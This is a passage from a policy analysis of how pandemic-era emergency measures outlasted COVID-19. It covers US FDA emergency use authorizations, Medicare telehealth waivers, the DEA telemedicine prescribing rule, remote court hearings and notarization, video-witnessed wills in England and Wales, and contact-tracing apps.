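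The FDA revoked all three vaccine authorizations on 27 August 2025. In *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products; Availability* (2025), it cited the existence of approved vaccines and widespread immunity from infection and vaccination, which had reduced severe illness and deaths. It said that safety concerns were not the basis for its decision. The FDA used the broadest ground in section 564, that "other circumstances" made revocation appropriate, and did not claim that the vaccines had stopped meeting the criteria for authorization.

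The approvals covered fewer people than the authorizations had: those aged 65 and over, and younger people with at least one condition that put them at high risk from COVID-19. The minimum age was six months for Moderna's vaccine, five years for Pfizer's and 12 years for Novavax's, according to RAPS (2025), the news service of a professional society for regulatory specialists. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the vaccines remained available to any patient who chose them after consulting a doctor, and presented the day's actions as fulfilling a promise to end the COVID-19 emergency. Older and high-risk people now had vaccines with ordinary approval, but for people under 65 without a high-risk condition the change was closer to a withdrawal, though there was no new finding that the vaccines were unsafe.

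### Why the authorizations outlived the emergency

Those revocations came more than two years after the public health emergency ended. HHS had declared the emergency in January 2020 under a different law, section 319 of the Public Health Service Act. A declaration under that section lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary extends it, and the Secretary repeatedly extended this one until it expired on 11 May 2023. The declarations under section 564 did not depend on the section 319 declaration, as the FDA's *FAQs* on the end of the emergency explain, and they continue until the Secretary terminates them.

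HHS also took a deliberate step to keep the authorizations going. On 15 March 2023, eight weeks before the public health emergency expired, the Secretary amended the February 2020 determination to also cover a "significant potential" for a public health emergency. The Secretary cited the continuing evolution of the Omicron variant, which might evade immunity from vaccines and weaken treatments such as monoclonal antibodies (Federal Register, 2023). This was a substantive reason at the time, but the change meant that the authorizations could continue for years without another decision, whereas the section 319 emergency had to be renewed every 90 days. Based on Kingdon's account of policy windows, one would expect the authorizations to last.

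In the same month, the FDA published two transition plans for medical devices, which two FDA officials described in the presentation *Medical Products Post-Public Health Emergency* (McCue and Sadove, 2023). One plan covered devices that the agency had allowed onto the market by choosing not to enforce certain rules, under 15 guidance documents. Their manufacturers had 180 days from 11 May 2023 to submit an ordinary application and have the FDA accept it for review. The other plan covered devices with EUAs. For these, the FDA promised 180 days' notice before the end of a declaration, so that companies had time to apply. Under both plans, a company that applied in time could generally keep selling its device while the FDA considered the application.

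This last provision reduces disruption when an emergency authorization ends, because hospitals need not discard devices that may soon gain clearance. It also lets some devices stay in use after their authorization has ended and before the FDA has decided whether they meet the ordinary standard. The second plan specified what would happen after the Secretary gave notice, but not when the Secretary had to give it.

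### The end of the COVID-19 declarations

That notice came more than three years later. On 29 June 2026, Kennedy determined that circumstances no longer justified the emergency use of COVID-19 products. The three device declarations, which cover diagnostic tests, respiratory protection and other devices, will end 180 days later, on 26 December 2026. The Rural Health Information Hub's *Emergency Use Authorization* (2026) summarizes the notice. The declaration for drugs and biological products will end on 29 June 2027, according to the hub's *Termination of Declaration Authorizing Emergency Use of Drug and Biological Products* (2026).

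According to the respiratory-care magazine RT, HHS reasoned that products with ordinary approval were now widely available and that companies had had several years to prepare. Kennedy said the decision would reinforce confidence that emergency powers are "temporary and targeted". By December, the oldest device declarations will have lasted almost seven years. The FDA published a notice of further authorizations, *Authorization of Emergency Use of Certain Medical Devices During COVID–19; Availability*, as recently as January 2026. If a device still lacks ordinary clearance in December but its manufacturer has an application under review by then, the agency does not intend to object to continued distribution, according to its *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19*.

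Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act, the HHS Secretary can issue a declaration that shields those who make, distribute or administer emergency medical products from most injury claims. The COVID-19 declaration covers manufacturers and distributors as well as the pharmacists, doctors and nurses who give vaccines (PharmTech, 2022). It is separate from the declarations under section 564, and HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) extended it to the end of 2029.

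| Legal basis | If the Secretary does nothing | End date for COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Public health emergency, section 319 | It lapses after 90 days | 11 May 2023 |
| Device declarations, section 564 | They continue | 26 December 2026 |
| Drug and biologics declaration, section 564 | It continues | 29 June 2027 |
| Liability protection, PREP Act | It ends on the date stated in the declaration | 31 December 2029 |

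Liability acts as a check after a product is in use, because injured patients can sue the manufacturer. An emergency authorization reduces the review before use, and the PREP Act removes much of this later check. The argument for this immunity is that companies might otherwise refuse to supply a product on short notice. PharmTech warned that ending it could reduce access to treatments and tests and affect the development of new ones. The argument is strongest early in an emergency, when a company has little safety data, and weaker for products that companies will have sold for years by 2029.

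Section 564 remains available for new emergencies. On 31 August 2026, two months after deciding to end the COVID-19 declarations, Kennedy issued HHS's *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2026) for drugs to treat pain in military casualties. The declaration has no end date and rests on a determination by the Secretary of War, which cites a heightened risk of attack on American forces, including with firearms and explosives. Section 564 requires only a significant potential for such an emergency.

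### Counting what became of the products

These cases do not show how often an emergency authorization leads to ordinary approval. The FDA had authorized 430 COVID-19 tests by September 2022, when it began to send most new tests through ordinary review, according to The Verge's *COVID-19 tests will no longer get emergency treatment at the FDA*. That total excludes drugs, vaccines and other devices, and it does not show how many of the 430 tests later gained clearance or were still on sale under an EUA in mid-2026.

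To calculate a conversion rate, a researcher would need to match each authorization, including revoked ones, with the FDA's records of ordinary clearances. The number of authorizations would still differ from the number of products, because some "umbrella" authorizations cover a whole type of device. For some of these, the FDA does not keep a list of the individual products.

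## Temporary waivers renewed again and again: telehealth in the United States

The FDA's COVID-19 authorizations lasted because the declarations behind them had no end date, whereas officials had to keep extending the telehealth waivers of 2020. Congress extended the waivers of Medicare's payment rules, and the DEA and HHS extended the waiver that let doctors prescribe controlled drugs to patients they had never met in person. The Medicare waivers are still mostly temporary, but a permanent rule is about to replace the prescribing waiver.

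### What the government waived

Before March 2020, Medicare paid for telehealth mainly in rural areas, and even there patients usually had to travel to an approved clinic for the video call. Only physicians and certain other professionals could bill for the call, they had to have treated the patient within the past three years, and audio-only calls did not qualify. In March 2020, the HHS Secretary waived many of these limits, according to *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026), an explainer from the health policy organisation KFF. Patients anywhere in the country could then take the call at home, from any practitioner who could bill Medicare, and for many services they could use a telephone without video.

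The DEA waived the examination rule in the Ryan Haight Act. The Act already allowed seven exceptions to that rule for telemedicine, including one for doctors with a special registration from the DEA. But twelve years after Congress passed the Act, the DEA still had not created the registration, so no doctor could use this permanent route.

### Medicare's moving deadline

The Medicare waivers were originally due to end with the public health emergency. Congress let them continue beyond it, and since December 2022 it has set five successive end dates.

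| Law | New end date |
|---|---|
| Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023 (December 2022) | 31 December 2024 |
| American Relief Act (December 2024) | 31 March 2025 |
| Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act (March 2025) | 30 September 2025 |
| Law ending the government shutdown (12 November 2025) | 30 January 2026 |
| Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026 (3 February 2026) | 31 December 2027 |

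Congress missed two of these deadlines. It was ready to extend the waivers again in September 2025, according to PBS's *Medicare patients go without needed treatment as government shutdown disrupts telehealth*, but budget talks stalled, the government shut down on 1 October and the vote never took place. Most of the old limits returned. The deal that reopened the government, which the House passed on 12 November, restored the waivers for less than three months, according to Health Law Advisor's *Congress Creates Yet Another Cliff for Medicare Telehealth Extensions*. They lapsed again on 30 January 2026, during a dispute over funding for the Department of Homeland Security, and returned four days later. Medicare paid retroactively for remote visits during the first gap, and the law firm McGuireWoods, in *Understanding Congress' Latest Extension of Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities*, expected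 it to do the same for the second.

Congress put each telehealth extension into a spending bill that it needed to pass anyway. Supporters therefore rarely had to find a policy window, and the waivers were easier to keep than Kingdon's account would suggest for a measure that expires unless renewed. But they lapsed whenever such a bill stalled over something else. Mondaq's *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities*, written shortly before the January deadline, found little disagreement in Congress about telehealth itself. Bills on telehealth alone have done worse. The CONNECT for Health Act, which would make several of the waivers permanent, has supporters in both parties, but as of March 2026 it had no vote scheduled.

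Some of the changes no longer depend on these deadlines. Congress lifted the limits on location for the treatment of substance use disorders in 2018 and for mental health care in the Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2021. Patients can permanently receive this care at home, by telephone if they cannot or do not want to use video. As a safeguard, the 2021 law also requires patients to see the practitioner in person within the six months before their first remote appointment and every year after that. Congress has repeatedly postponed this requirement, which KFF now expects to take effect in January 2028.

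### What the first lapse did to visits

The shutdown created a natural experiment because Medicare's coverage ended on a known date for reasons unrelated to how well telehealth worked. *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown* (Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) used records from health systems that run Epic's software to compare 1–17 October with the previous three months. The share of office visits that took place remotely fell by 24% among patients in traditional Medicare and by 13% among those in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits. The researchers think clinicians were unsure whether the government would pay them later. The American Telemedicine Association estimated that about 30% of hospitals and health systems had stopped offering telehealth to Medicare patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems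 pause Medicare telehealth visits during government shutdown*.

Medicare Advantage plans can cover telehealth whether or not the waivers are in force, so their patients serve as a rough control group. If something else in October caused the 13% fall among them, the lapse itself reduced the remote share in traditional Medicare by only about 13% (0.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 0.87). But some hospitals may have paused remote visits for everyone on Medicare to avoid confusion. In that case the lapse also caused the fall in Medicare Advantage, and the full 24% fall in traditional Medicare is the better estimate of its effect. A comparison with the same weeks of 2024 would help show which explanation is right.

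Either way, at least three quarters of the remote share survived. This is a poor guide to what would happen if the waivers ended for good, because many clinicians expected Congress to restore payment and mental health care stayed covered throughout. In a research letter, Terrence Liu and colleagues estimated that Medicare patients had 45.1% of their mental health visits remotely between 2021 and 2023, but only 3.3% of their other visits (summarised in HealthDay's *Use of Telehealth Much Greater for Mental Health Versus Non-Mental Health Conditions*, 2026). Telehealth is therefore already rare in the services most at risk from a permanent end to the waivers.

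### Peak, fall and plateau

Most of the emergency use of telehealth disappeared while the rules were still relaxed. The *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, gives the share of patients who used telehealth at least once in a year, among everyone in traditional Medicare who received a service that telehealth could provide.

| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (preliminary) |
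|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 34% | 29% | 25% | 25% | 23% |

The number of users fell from 14.8 million to 6.4 million over the same period. Kyles (2026), in *Telehealth claims continue to fall, as eligibility wavers*, suggests that the shutdown might explain the dip in 2025. The shutdown can explain only part of the dip, because a patient who had even one remote visit in the other ten months still counts as a user.

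The fall is steeper when measured by visits. Telehealth made up more than 40% of Medicare's outpatient visits in the first months of the pandemic and more recently about 5%, according to Mehrotra and colleagues. In primary care, it has stayed at 6–7% of appointments since mid-2023, according to an Epic study described in *Telehealth plateaus in primary care* (Becker's Hospital Review).

The plateau is still far above the level before the pandemic. KFF puts use at nearly twice that level, but its baseline, the first quarter of 2020, includes the last weeks of March, when the waivers had already begun. *Telemedicine Adoption, US Ambulatory Visits, and Total Medical Spending, 2019-2023* (Mafi, Vangala and colleagues, 2026) analysed insurance claims in which telemedicine made up only about a quarter of one percent of visits in 2019.

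Some hospitals are now cutting back on telehealth for reasons unrelated to the law. Dartmouth Health and Mass General Brigham have reduced their virtual programmes, and the experts interviewed in *In a challenging financial landscape, health systems adjust virtual care programs* (Vaidya, 2026) blamed tight budgets and unrealistic expectations.

### Cost, quality and fraud

Legislators' main worry about permanent coverage is cost. A video call can replace a trip to the doctor, but its convenience can also lead people to seek care they would otherwise have done without. Mafi and colleagues tested this with data on 3.04 million insured adults. They compared how visits and spending changed between 2019 and 2021–2023 in the fifth of US hospital regions that used telemedicine most in 2020 and the fifth that used it least. Visits fell 2.4% further and spending 0.5% further in the high-use regions,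 but neither difference was statistically significant.

They conclude that the findings ease concerns about large spending increases. The estimate for visits supports this conclusion fairly well, since its 95% confidence interval runs from an 8.1% decrease to a 3.6% increase. The interval for spending runs from a 13.1% decrease to a 13.9% increase, so it does not rule out a large increase. The regions also differed in other ways. About 94% of patients in the high-use group lived in urban areas, compared with 47% in the low-use group. The researchers adjusted for this, but the pandemic may have affected urban and rural areas differently in ways they could not measure.

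A comparison between medical specialties also suggests that telehealth added few visits. *The volume of outpatient office visits did not increase for specialties* covers 539 million office visits by 60.5 million patients. After the pandemic began, total visits fell by 18% in the specialties that relied most on telehealth and by 14% in those that relied on it least. If convenience had created much extra demand, the first group should have lost fewer visits than the second. But earlier studies that KFF reviewed found modest increases in visits and spending where telehealth was common, so the effect on cost is probably small, and its direction is unsettled.

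There is less evidence on quality. Mafi and colleagues found no significant change in preventive screening or emergency department visits, both of which bad remote care might affect. They did not measure missed diagnoses or patients' recovery.

The HHS inspector general looked for signs of fraud in bills from the first year of the pandemic and found that 0.2% of the providers who billed for telehealth had billing patterns that posed a high risk to Medicare. KFF reads this as little evidence of widespread misuse, although prosecutors and regulators have sued several telehealth companies over false claims. That year, ordinary practices improvised most remote visits, and companies built around telehealth may behave differently. Until recently, Medicare's bills did not reliably distinguish between the two. The February 2026 law, passed almost six years after the waivers began, orders new billing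 codes for visits that practitioners provide through virtual platforms. Baker Donelson expects the codes to make auditing easier (*Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended for Several More Years*).

### The prescribing waiver becomes a rule

The DEA's waiver had its own series of deadlines. The DEA and HHS issued the first temporary rule in May 2023, as the public health emergency ended, and it ran to November of that year. The second, issued in October 2023, ran to the end of 2024. The third and fourth each added a year, and the fourth appeared on 31 December 2025, the day the third expired.

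The final rule, which DEA published on 2 December 2026, creates the registration that Congress provided for in 2008. It comes in two types, which differ in the schedules, or legal classes, of controlled drugs they cover. The Telemedicine Prescribing Registration covers Schedules III to V, which include benzodiazepines and the addiction treatment buprenorphine. To get one, practitioners attest that they expect to treat patients for whom an in-person examination would be a significant burden. They need no further proof (Foley & Lardner, *DEA Special Registration For Telemedicine Rule*, 2026). The Advanced Telemedicine Prescribing Registration also covers Schedule II, which contains the most tightly restricted drugs that doctors can prescribe, including many opioids and the stimulants used for attention deficit disorders. It is open only to practitioners in psychiatry, hospice care, palliative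 care, long-term care, paediatrics, neurology or oncology. Most practitioners also need a DEA registration for each state where they have patients, at $55 per state.

Before prescribing, the practitioner must verify the patient's identity and check the state databases that record controlled-drug prescriptions. The database check is meant to reveal patients who obtain the same drug from several doctors. It covers the patient's state, the practitioner's state, states that share data with either, and any state where the practitioner has reason to think the patient could collect the drug.

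The requirements arrive in stages:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The rule takes effect, and the old waiver continues alongside it |
| 15 June 2027 (expected) | The DEA opens applications |
| 15 August 2027 | The old waiver ends, but practitioners who have applied can continue while the DEA considers their applications |
| 1 January 2028 | Prescriptions must follow a new format, and pharmacies must report data on certain drugs |
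| 1 January 2032 | Practitioners must report their new patients and prescription volumes each year |

The permanent rule's overlap until August is in effect a fifth extension. The late reporting dates matter more, because the reports could help show how many remote prescriptions are inappropriate and how many of the drugs reach someone other than the patient, which regulators call diversion. The 2024 total of more than 7 million remote prescriptions does not show either, and practitioners' reports will start five years after the rule takes effect.

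Groups representing doctors and telehealth companies mostly welcomed the rule. ATA Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, applauded it. Vaidya (2026), in *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances*, reports that telehealth lobbyists also warned that some provisions could restrict access to drugs. The DEA had already dropped several stricter proposals, including one that would have required remote prescriptions to make up less than half of a practitioner's Schedule II prescriptions and another that would have required doctor and patient to be in the same state for those drugs. The American Medical Association's *DEA strikes balance in telemedicine rule for controlled substances* lists the end of the 50% limit among the changes the association had asked for.

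The rule did less for people worried about diversion. *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule*, in Psychiatric Times, reports that public comments on the proposal had raised concerns about the overprescribing of stimulants. The DEA still abandoned its plan to register online platforms. Practitioners must disclose which platforms they work with, but the rule makes individual clinicians responsible for prescribing carefully, even where a company recruits the patients and may profit from the volume of prescriptions.

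### Why one extension led to another

The first temporary rule would have phased out the prescribing waiver. Patients who already had a telemedicine relationship with a doctor would get an extra year after November 2023, but new patients would need an in-person examination, so the number of patients relying on the waiver would stop growing. Before that cut-off arrived, the second rule extended the waiver to everyone. Each extension was reasonable given how many patients already relied on the waiver, but it also allowed more to begin treatment with doctors they had never met. If the waiver had then ended, these patients would have had to find another doctor, get an examination or go without a drug that can be dangerous to stop suddenly.

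Supporters of Medicare telehealth used the lapse in coverage to argue for renewing the waivers. Before the January 2026 deadline, the Alliance for Connected Care's *Medicare Telehealth Impact Statements January 2026* (2026) collected accounts of harm from the autumn, including one from a patient who had missed an appointment with an immunologist and was left without an order for treatment. The American Medical Association cited the 24% fall in visits when it asked Congress to make the waivers permanent, Becker's Hospital Review reported. The harm is a good reason not to end coverage overnight, but it is much weaker evidence that Medicare should have covered the visits in the first place, because stopping any service without warning will harm people who have relied on it for five years.

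The number of Medicare patients using telehealth fell every year, but those who still depended on it were often the ones who would find it hardest to return to in-person care. In 2024, 36% of beneficiaries who qualified through a long-term disability used telehealth, compared with 23% of those who qualified by age. In the two-threshold model, the total benefit of the waivers fell after the crisis, but the harm from removing them stayed high for a smaller group. Congress could have kept the waivers for that group alone, but it renewed them for everyone, which avoided a dispute over who should lose coverage.

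Mafi and colleagues offer a more favourable explanation, that policymakers extended the waivers to gather information about visits and spending. Their study shows that the extra years did produce some, so the extensions brought learning as well as entrenchment. But Congress set its deadlines to fit the budget calendar, and none of the extensions made renewal depend on the research findings. Because the deadlines were short, Mehrotra and colleagues report, providers had to plan staff and technology around the possibility that coverage could end with little notice. Hospitals therefore lacked the certainty to invest, even though the waivers lasted long enough for patients to rely on them.

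### Licensing waivers, which mostly ended

American doctors normally need a licence in the state where the patient is at the time of the call. During the pandemic, states waived this rule to varying degrees for doctors licensed elsewhere. Most of those waivers ended with the states' own emergency orders or soon afterwards.

Patients also depended on the waivers. *From Expansion to Expiration*, a review of 19 studies, reports that after the waivers expired, patients who received care across state lines had 10% lower odds of a telemedicine visit and 27% lower odds of an in-person visit. Licensing alone doesn't easily explain the lower odds of an in-person visit, since patients could still travel to the doctor. Some may have stopped travelling because they could no longer have follow-up appointments by video, or the patients being compared may have differed in other ways.

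Medicare's waivers probably outlasted the licensing waivers partly because Congress could renew them for the whole country with one vote, while keeping the licensing waivers would have taken a separate decision in each state. The patients affected were scattered, and their doctors practised, and usually voted, in other states. Many states have instead joined licensure compacts, agreements that let doctors who meet a common standard practise in several states or obtain additional licences faster. Each participating state must pass ordinary legislation to join a compact, which does not expire with Medicare's waivers at the end of 2027.

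## Emergency orders written into ordinary law: remote hearings and remote notarization

Medicare's telehealth waivers depended on Congress, but many courts could make their emergency practices permanent themselves. In most US states, the highest court or a council of judges writes much of the court system's procedure, so the judges who moved hearings online in 2020 could later decide which ones to keep online. Notaries, who confirm the identity of people signing documents such as deeds, usually needed a new statute to keep working remotely. Both practices survived in much of the United States, but in 2023 federal criminal courts lost their emergency authority to hold hearings by video.

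### How state courts kept remote hearings

On 19 March 2020, the two highest courts in Texas ordered judges not to hold non-essential hearings in person if doing so would break limits on the size of gatherings. The state's judiciary bought every judge a Zoom licence, and by late 2021 about 1,500 trial courts were using Zoom, according to *The Use of Remote Hearings in Texas State Courts* (Ostrom, Douglas and colleagues, 2021).

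In April 2022, Minnesota Chief Justice Lorie Gildea issued an order that ended the emergency rules and announced their replacement, according to the Minnesota Judicial Branch's *oneCourtMN Hearings Initiative Policy Revised Effective January 3, 2023* (2022). From June, a statewide policy set a default, online or in person, for each type of non-criminal hearing. Many family, eviction and harassment cases stayed online, while hearings with evidence usually returned to the courtroom, CBS News reported. The state's Judicial Council had committed to remote hearings for the long term but treated the details as provisional, revising them in January 2023 and putting a new framework into force on 3 February 2025. Under that framework, local courts must ask the council if they want to depart from the defaults, according to the Minnesota Judicial Branch.

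By late 2022, Minnesota's courts held 60% of all hearings and more than 80% of non-criminal hearings remotely, according to the Minnesota State Court Administrator's Office's *oneCourtMN Hearings Initiative Justice Partner Meeting Summary* (2022). The office's *Resources and Practices Time Study* (2024) found that 65% of hearings were remote in June 2023 in a sample of 15 of the state's 87 counties, chosen for variety rather than at random. These figures predate the 2025 framework, which may have changed the share.

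California's courts held nearly 1.75 million remote proceedings between September 2024 and August 2025, according to the Daily Journal's *California courts log 1.75 million remote hearings as satisfaction tops 90%* (2026). This figure doesn't give the share of all proceedings that were remote, but it shows that remote hearings had become routine there too. Lawmakers have repeatedly extended the temporary authorization for these hearings, which now runs only through 2027. They have also added a useful requirement that the courts report on how they use remote technology.

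### Why federal criminal courts went back

Before the pandemic, federal rules allowed some criminal proceedings by video if the defendant consented in writing. The CARES Act, the relief law that Congress passed in March 2020, added telephone hearings and allowed more kinds of proceeding, including guilty pleas and sentencings. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Judiciary and the Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security Act* explains that the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, first had to find that the emergency would materially affect the courts. The chief judge of each district then decided whether to allow remote proceedings there, which still required the defendant's consent.

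Congress had set this authority to expire 30 days after the national emergency ended. President Biden signed a resolution ending the emergency on 10 April 2023, so the authority expired on 10 May, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia's *Amended Standing Order 2023-12* (2023). The older rules applied again the next day, without anyone having to decide that video hearings had failed.

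In April 2025, the Judicial Conference committee that oversees the federal criminal rules voted unanimously against loosening Rule 43, which requires defendants to be present when they first appear in court, enter a plea and receive a sentence (Bloomberg Law, *Judiciary Rejects Expanding Videoconferences in Criminal Cases*, 2025). After the lapse, supporters of remote hearings in the federal courts had to persuade a committee to amend a rule that was already back in force, whereas opponents in Minnesota would have had to change an existing practice.

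### England and Wales

In England and Wales, Parliament made the emergency power to hold remote criminal hearings permanent and widened it. The *Coronavirus Act 2020* had let defendants, witnesses and lawyers join criminal hearings by audio or video link. Many of the Act's provisions were to expire automatically after two years, on 24 March 2022, according to Tax Journal's *Remote tribunal hearings confirmed*. In April 2022, Parliament passed the *Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022*, which lets a criminal court require or permit a person to take part by live link. The temporary live-link provisions ended on 28 June.

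Under the emergency law, judges could let the public watch remotely only when the whole hearing was by video or audio. According to the News Media Association's *Expanded Remote Hearing Powers Come Into Force* (2022), they can now also allow it for hearings held entirely in a courtroom, if it serves the interests of justice, the court has the technology and the administrative burden is reasonable. In its factsheet *Audio and video live links*, the government said the temporary provisions for people taking part in criminal hearings had "worked well" and that permanent ones would help courts run more efficiently.

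Before the law passed, Fair Trials' *Joint Briefing on PCSC Bill for HoL Committee Stage* (2022) warned the House of Lords that the clause on live links covered whole trials, bail hearings and sentencing, and could harm children and vulnerable defendants. It also argued that the safeguards gave judges broad, unspecific discretion and were weaker than those in existing law on live links in police interviews. A temporary rule with the same weakness would at least have come back to Parliament for renewal.

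### What the studies found

The most worrying evidence about remote hearings is much older than the pandemic. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, moved most felony bail hearings to closed-circuit television in June 1999 to save time, without first testing the effect on defendants. Diamond, Bowman and colleagues (2010), in *Efficiency and Cost*, analysed 645,117 bail decisions from 1991 to 2007, checking whether the inflation-adjusted monthly average departed from its earlier trend when the television hearings began. They found that average bail jumped by 51% at that point. In separate analyses of six felonies, the increases ranged from 58% for armed robbery to 90% for residential burglary.

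Homicide and serious sexual assault cases kept live hearings and served as a control group. Their average bail rose by 13%, which was not statistically significant. The estimate is imprecise because these cases made up less than 3% of the total, but its standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly −5% to +31%, below the 51% rise in cases that moved to remote hearings.

The study shows convincingly that the new procedure raised bail, but not which part was responsible. The picture was black and white and sometimes flickered, hearings lasted about 30 seconds, and the public defender in the courtroom had never met the client. Better cameras would improve only the picture. The UNC Criminal Justice Innovation Lab's *Impact of Remote Bail Proceedings on Bail Decisions* found no research on misdemeanours or on other conditions of release, and notes that the study covered only felonies and bail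 amounts.

Studies of hearing length disagree. Ostrom and colleagues at the National Center for State Courts asked 52 judges in eight Texas counties to log their time for three weeks in April 2021. Remote pretrial hearings averaged 70 minutes, 34% longer than the 52-minute average for in-person hearings. These averages give 11 types of case equal weight, although one type had only five in-person hearings. Weighting the types by their number of remote hearings raises the difference to about 42%. Some judges logged several hearings as one block, so the times overstate the length of a single hearing.

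In focus groups, the judges blamed the longer hearings on technical trouble and poor preparation, but also said that more people turned up. Some hearings may therefore have taken longer because a tenant or a grandparent took part, which is a benefit as well as a loss of efficiency.

Minnesota's study, two years later, found almost no difference in hearing length. Its 7,864 hearings, most of them remote, averaged 8 minutes, compared with 7 in 2019, when nearly all hearings were in person. Lawyers and court staff had had time to learn the software, and the study left out trials, so it does not show that the Texas judges were wrong about 2021.

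Evidence on missed appearances is more favourable but less rigorous. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the failure-to-appear rate in eviction cases fell from 40% in 2019 to 13% in February 2021, according to StateTech's *Judges Observe Increased Participation in Virtual Hearings* (2023). There was no control group, and a federal moratorium protected many tenants from eviction in early 2021, so the cases that still reached court may have differed from those in 2019. Texas judges also reported fewer missed appearances in both civil and criminal cases, but the study did not count them.

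The Cook County results were available a decade before the pandemic, and the Texas results appeared a few months before Minnesota and Parliament adopted their 2022 rules. Minnesota's time study came too late for its first decision, but the courts used it to prepare the 2025 framework. Courts therefore knew a fair amount about convenience and attendance when they made remote hearings permanent, but had little evidence on whether modern video changes what judges decide. Later satisfaction surveys do not provide that evidence. California collected 44,526 responses, 56% of them from court workers, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report Shows Strong Support for Remote Court Proceedings* (2026).

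### Notaries on video

In a remote online notarization, the signer and the notary meet on a live video call. If the notary does not know the signer, outside services typically check an identity document and ask questions drawn from the signer's personal records. The signer then signs an electronic document, the notary adds an electronic seal, and the system stores a recording of the call. If someone later alleges forgery, a court can watch the signing, which is rarely possible with a signature on paper.

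Several states had passed permanent remote notarization laws before the pandemic, beginning with Virginia in 2011. In 2018, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, added remote notarization to its model law on notaries, so other legislatures had a text to copy. At least 34 states had such statutes by May 2021 (Partington and Assayag, *The Secure Notarization Act Is Reintroduced in the U.S. Senate*, 2021), and nearly every state allowed remote notarization by April 2025 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Cramer Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Authorize Remote Online Notarizations Nationwide*, 2025). These totals include laws from before 2020, so they overstate how many states acted because of the emergency.

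In New York, remote notarization lapsed for about 19 months between the governor's emergency order and a permanent system. Governor Andrew Cuomo allowed notaries to work by video in March 2020, but that permission ended with the state's emergency in June 2021. The permanent system, created by statute, began in January 2023.

The federal SECURE Notarization Act would authorize remote notarization nationwide and require states to recognise one another's remote notarizations. Notaries would have to record each session (Congress Docket, 2025) and confirm identity through personal knowledge or two separate outside checks (LegisTrack, *SECURE Notarization Act of 2025*, 2025). Members introduced the current versions in the House in March 2025 and in the Senate that May. Both were still in committee in June 2026.

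### Wills witnessed by video

The Wills Act 1837 requires two witnesses to be present when a person in England and Wales signs a will. In September 2020, the government used an existing power to let them attend by video, and backdated the change to 31 January 2020. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, explains in *Video-witnessing wills* that it would have preferred to let judges accept wills that broke the formal rules but clearly expressed the dead person's wishes. That would have required an Act of Parliament, and there was little time to pass one.

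The government extended the order once, to 31 January 2024, while the Law Commission considered whether to make the change permanent, according to Which?'s *Video witnessed wills extended until 2024*. It then let the order lapse. Which?'s *Witnessing of wills by video comes to an end* quotes the justice minister Mike Freer, who said that the special circumstances no longer applied. He also said that video witnessing carried a greater risk of mistakes in the formalities and of undue influence (pressure on the person making the will). The Law Commission did not publish its recommendations until May 2025.

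The minister's concern has some merit. A camera may not show who else is in the room, and by the time anyone disputes a will, the person who made it is dead. Notaries working by video may also be unable to see who else is in the room, but their clients can usually still testify in a dispute.

### Who wanted the change and who paid for it

Remote notarization benefited from a law drafted in advance, much as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict, and from organised users. Mortgage lenders and title insurers need large numbers of notarized signatures and have trade associations to lobby for them, whereas most people make a will only a few times in their lives. Remote hearings had similar support among lawyers. In a June 2020 survey that Ostrom and colleagues cite, over 73% of Texas attorneys who responded called them effective.

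Courts that kept remote hearings also bore little of the possible harm. California's courts did spend $77.8 million on technology in one year, or about $44 per remote proceeding if all the money went to those proceedings. But the lawyers and litigants whom courts surveyed saved on travel and waiting, and sheriffs spent less on moving prisoners. If video leads to higher bail, the people harmed are mainly defendants, who have much less influence over court policy. Convenience did not always decide the matter, since the federal rules committee could have had the same convenience but voted against it.

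The harm from televised hearings in Cook County went unmeasured for years, even as defence lawyers complained about them. In 2005, a committee of prominent lawyers called for the hearings to be abolished. A class action followed in 2006, and the researchers obtained the bail records through a subpoena in that case. They gave their preliminary results to the lawyers on 11 December 2008. Four days later, the court dismissed the suit as moot because the county had returned to live hearings after nine and a half years.

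## Switching a system off, and data reused for other purposes: COVID-19 contact-tracing apps

Most governments shut down their COVID-19 contact-tracing apps within two to four years, much faster than Cook County ended its televised bail hearings, although millions of people had installed the apps. The apps used Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, to record which phones had been close to each other, so they could warn people if someone they had met tested positive. Before the apps shut down, police and officials in several countries had used pandemic tracing data for purposes unrelated to health.

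### Two designs

In spring 2020, Apple and Google built a contact-tracing system into their phone software and let public health authorities build apps on it. UK Health Security Agency's *NHS COVID-19 app* (2023), the privacy notice for the app in England and Wales, explains how it worked. Each phone generated a new key every day, and every 15 minutes it broadcast a new code linked to that key. Nearby phones stored the codes they received for 14 days. If a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, the app uploaded the daily keys for the period when the user could have infected others. A central server sent these keys to every phone with the app, and each phone checked them against the codes it had stored. When a phone found a match, it estimated the risk from how long the contact lasted and how close the phones were, and showed an alert if the risk was high enough.

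The phones did the matching, so the server never received a list of who had met whom. The design still left a small privacy gap, because someone who had met only one other user could work out who had tested positive.

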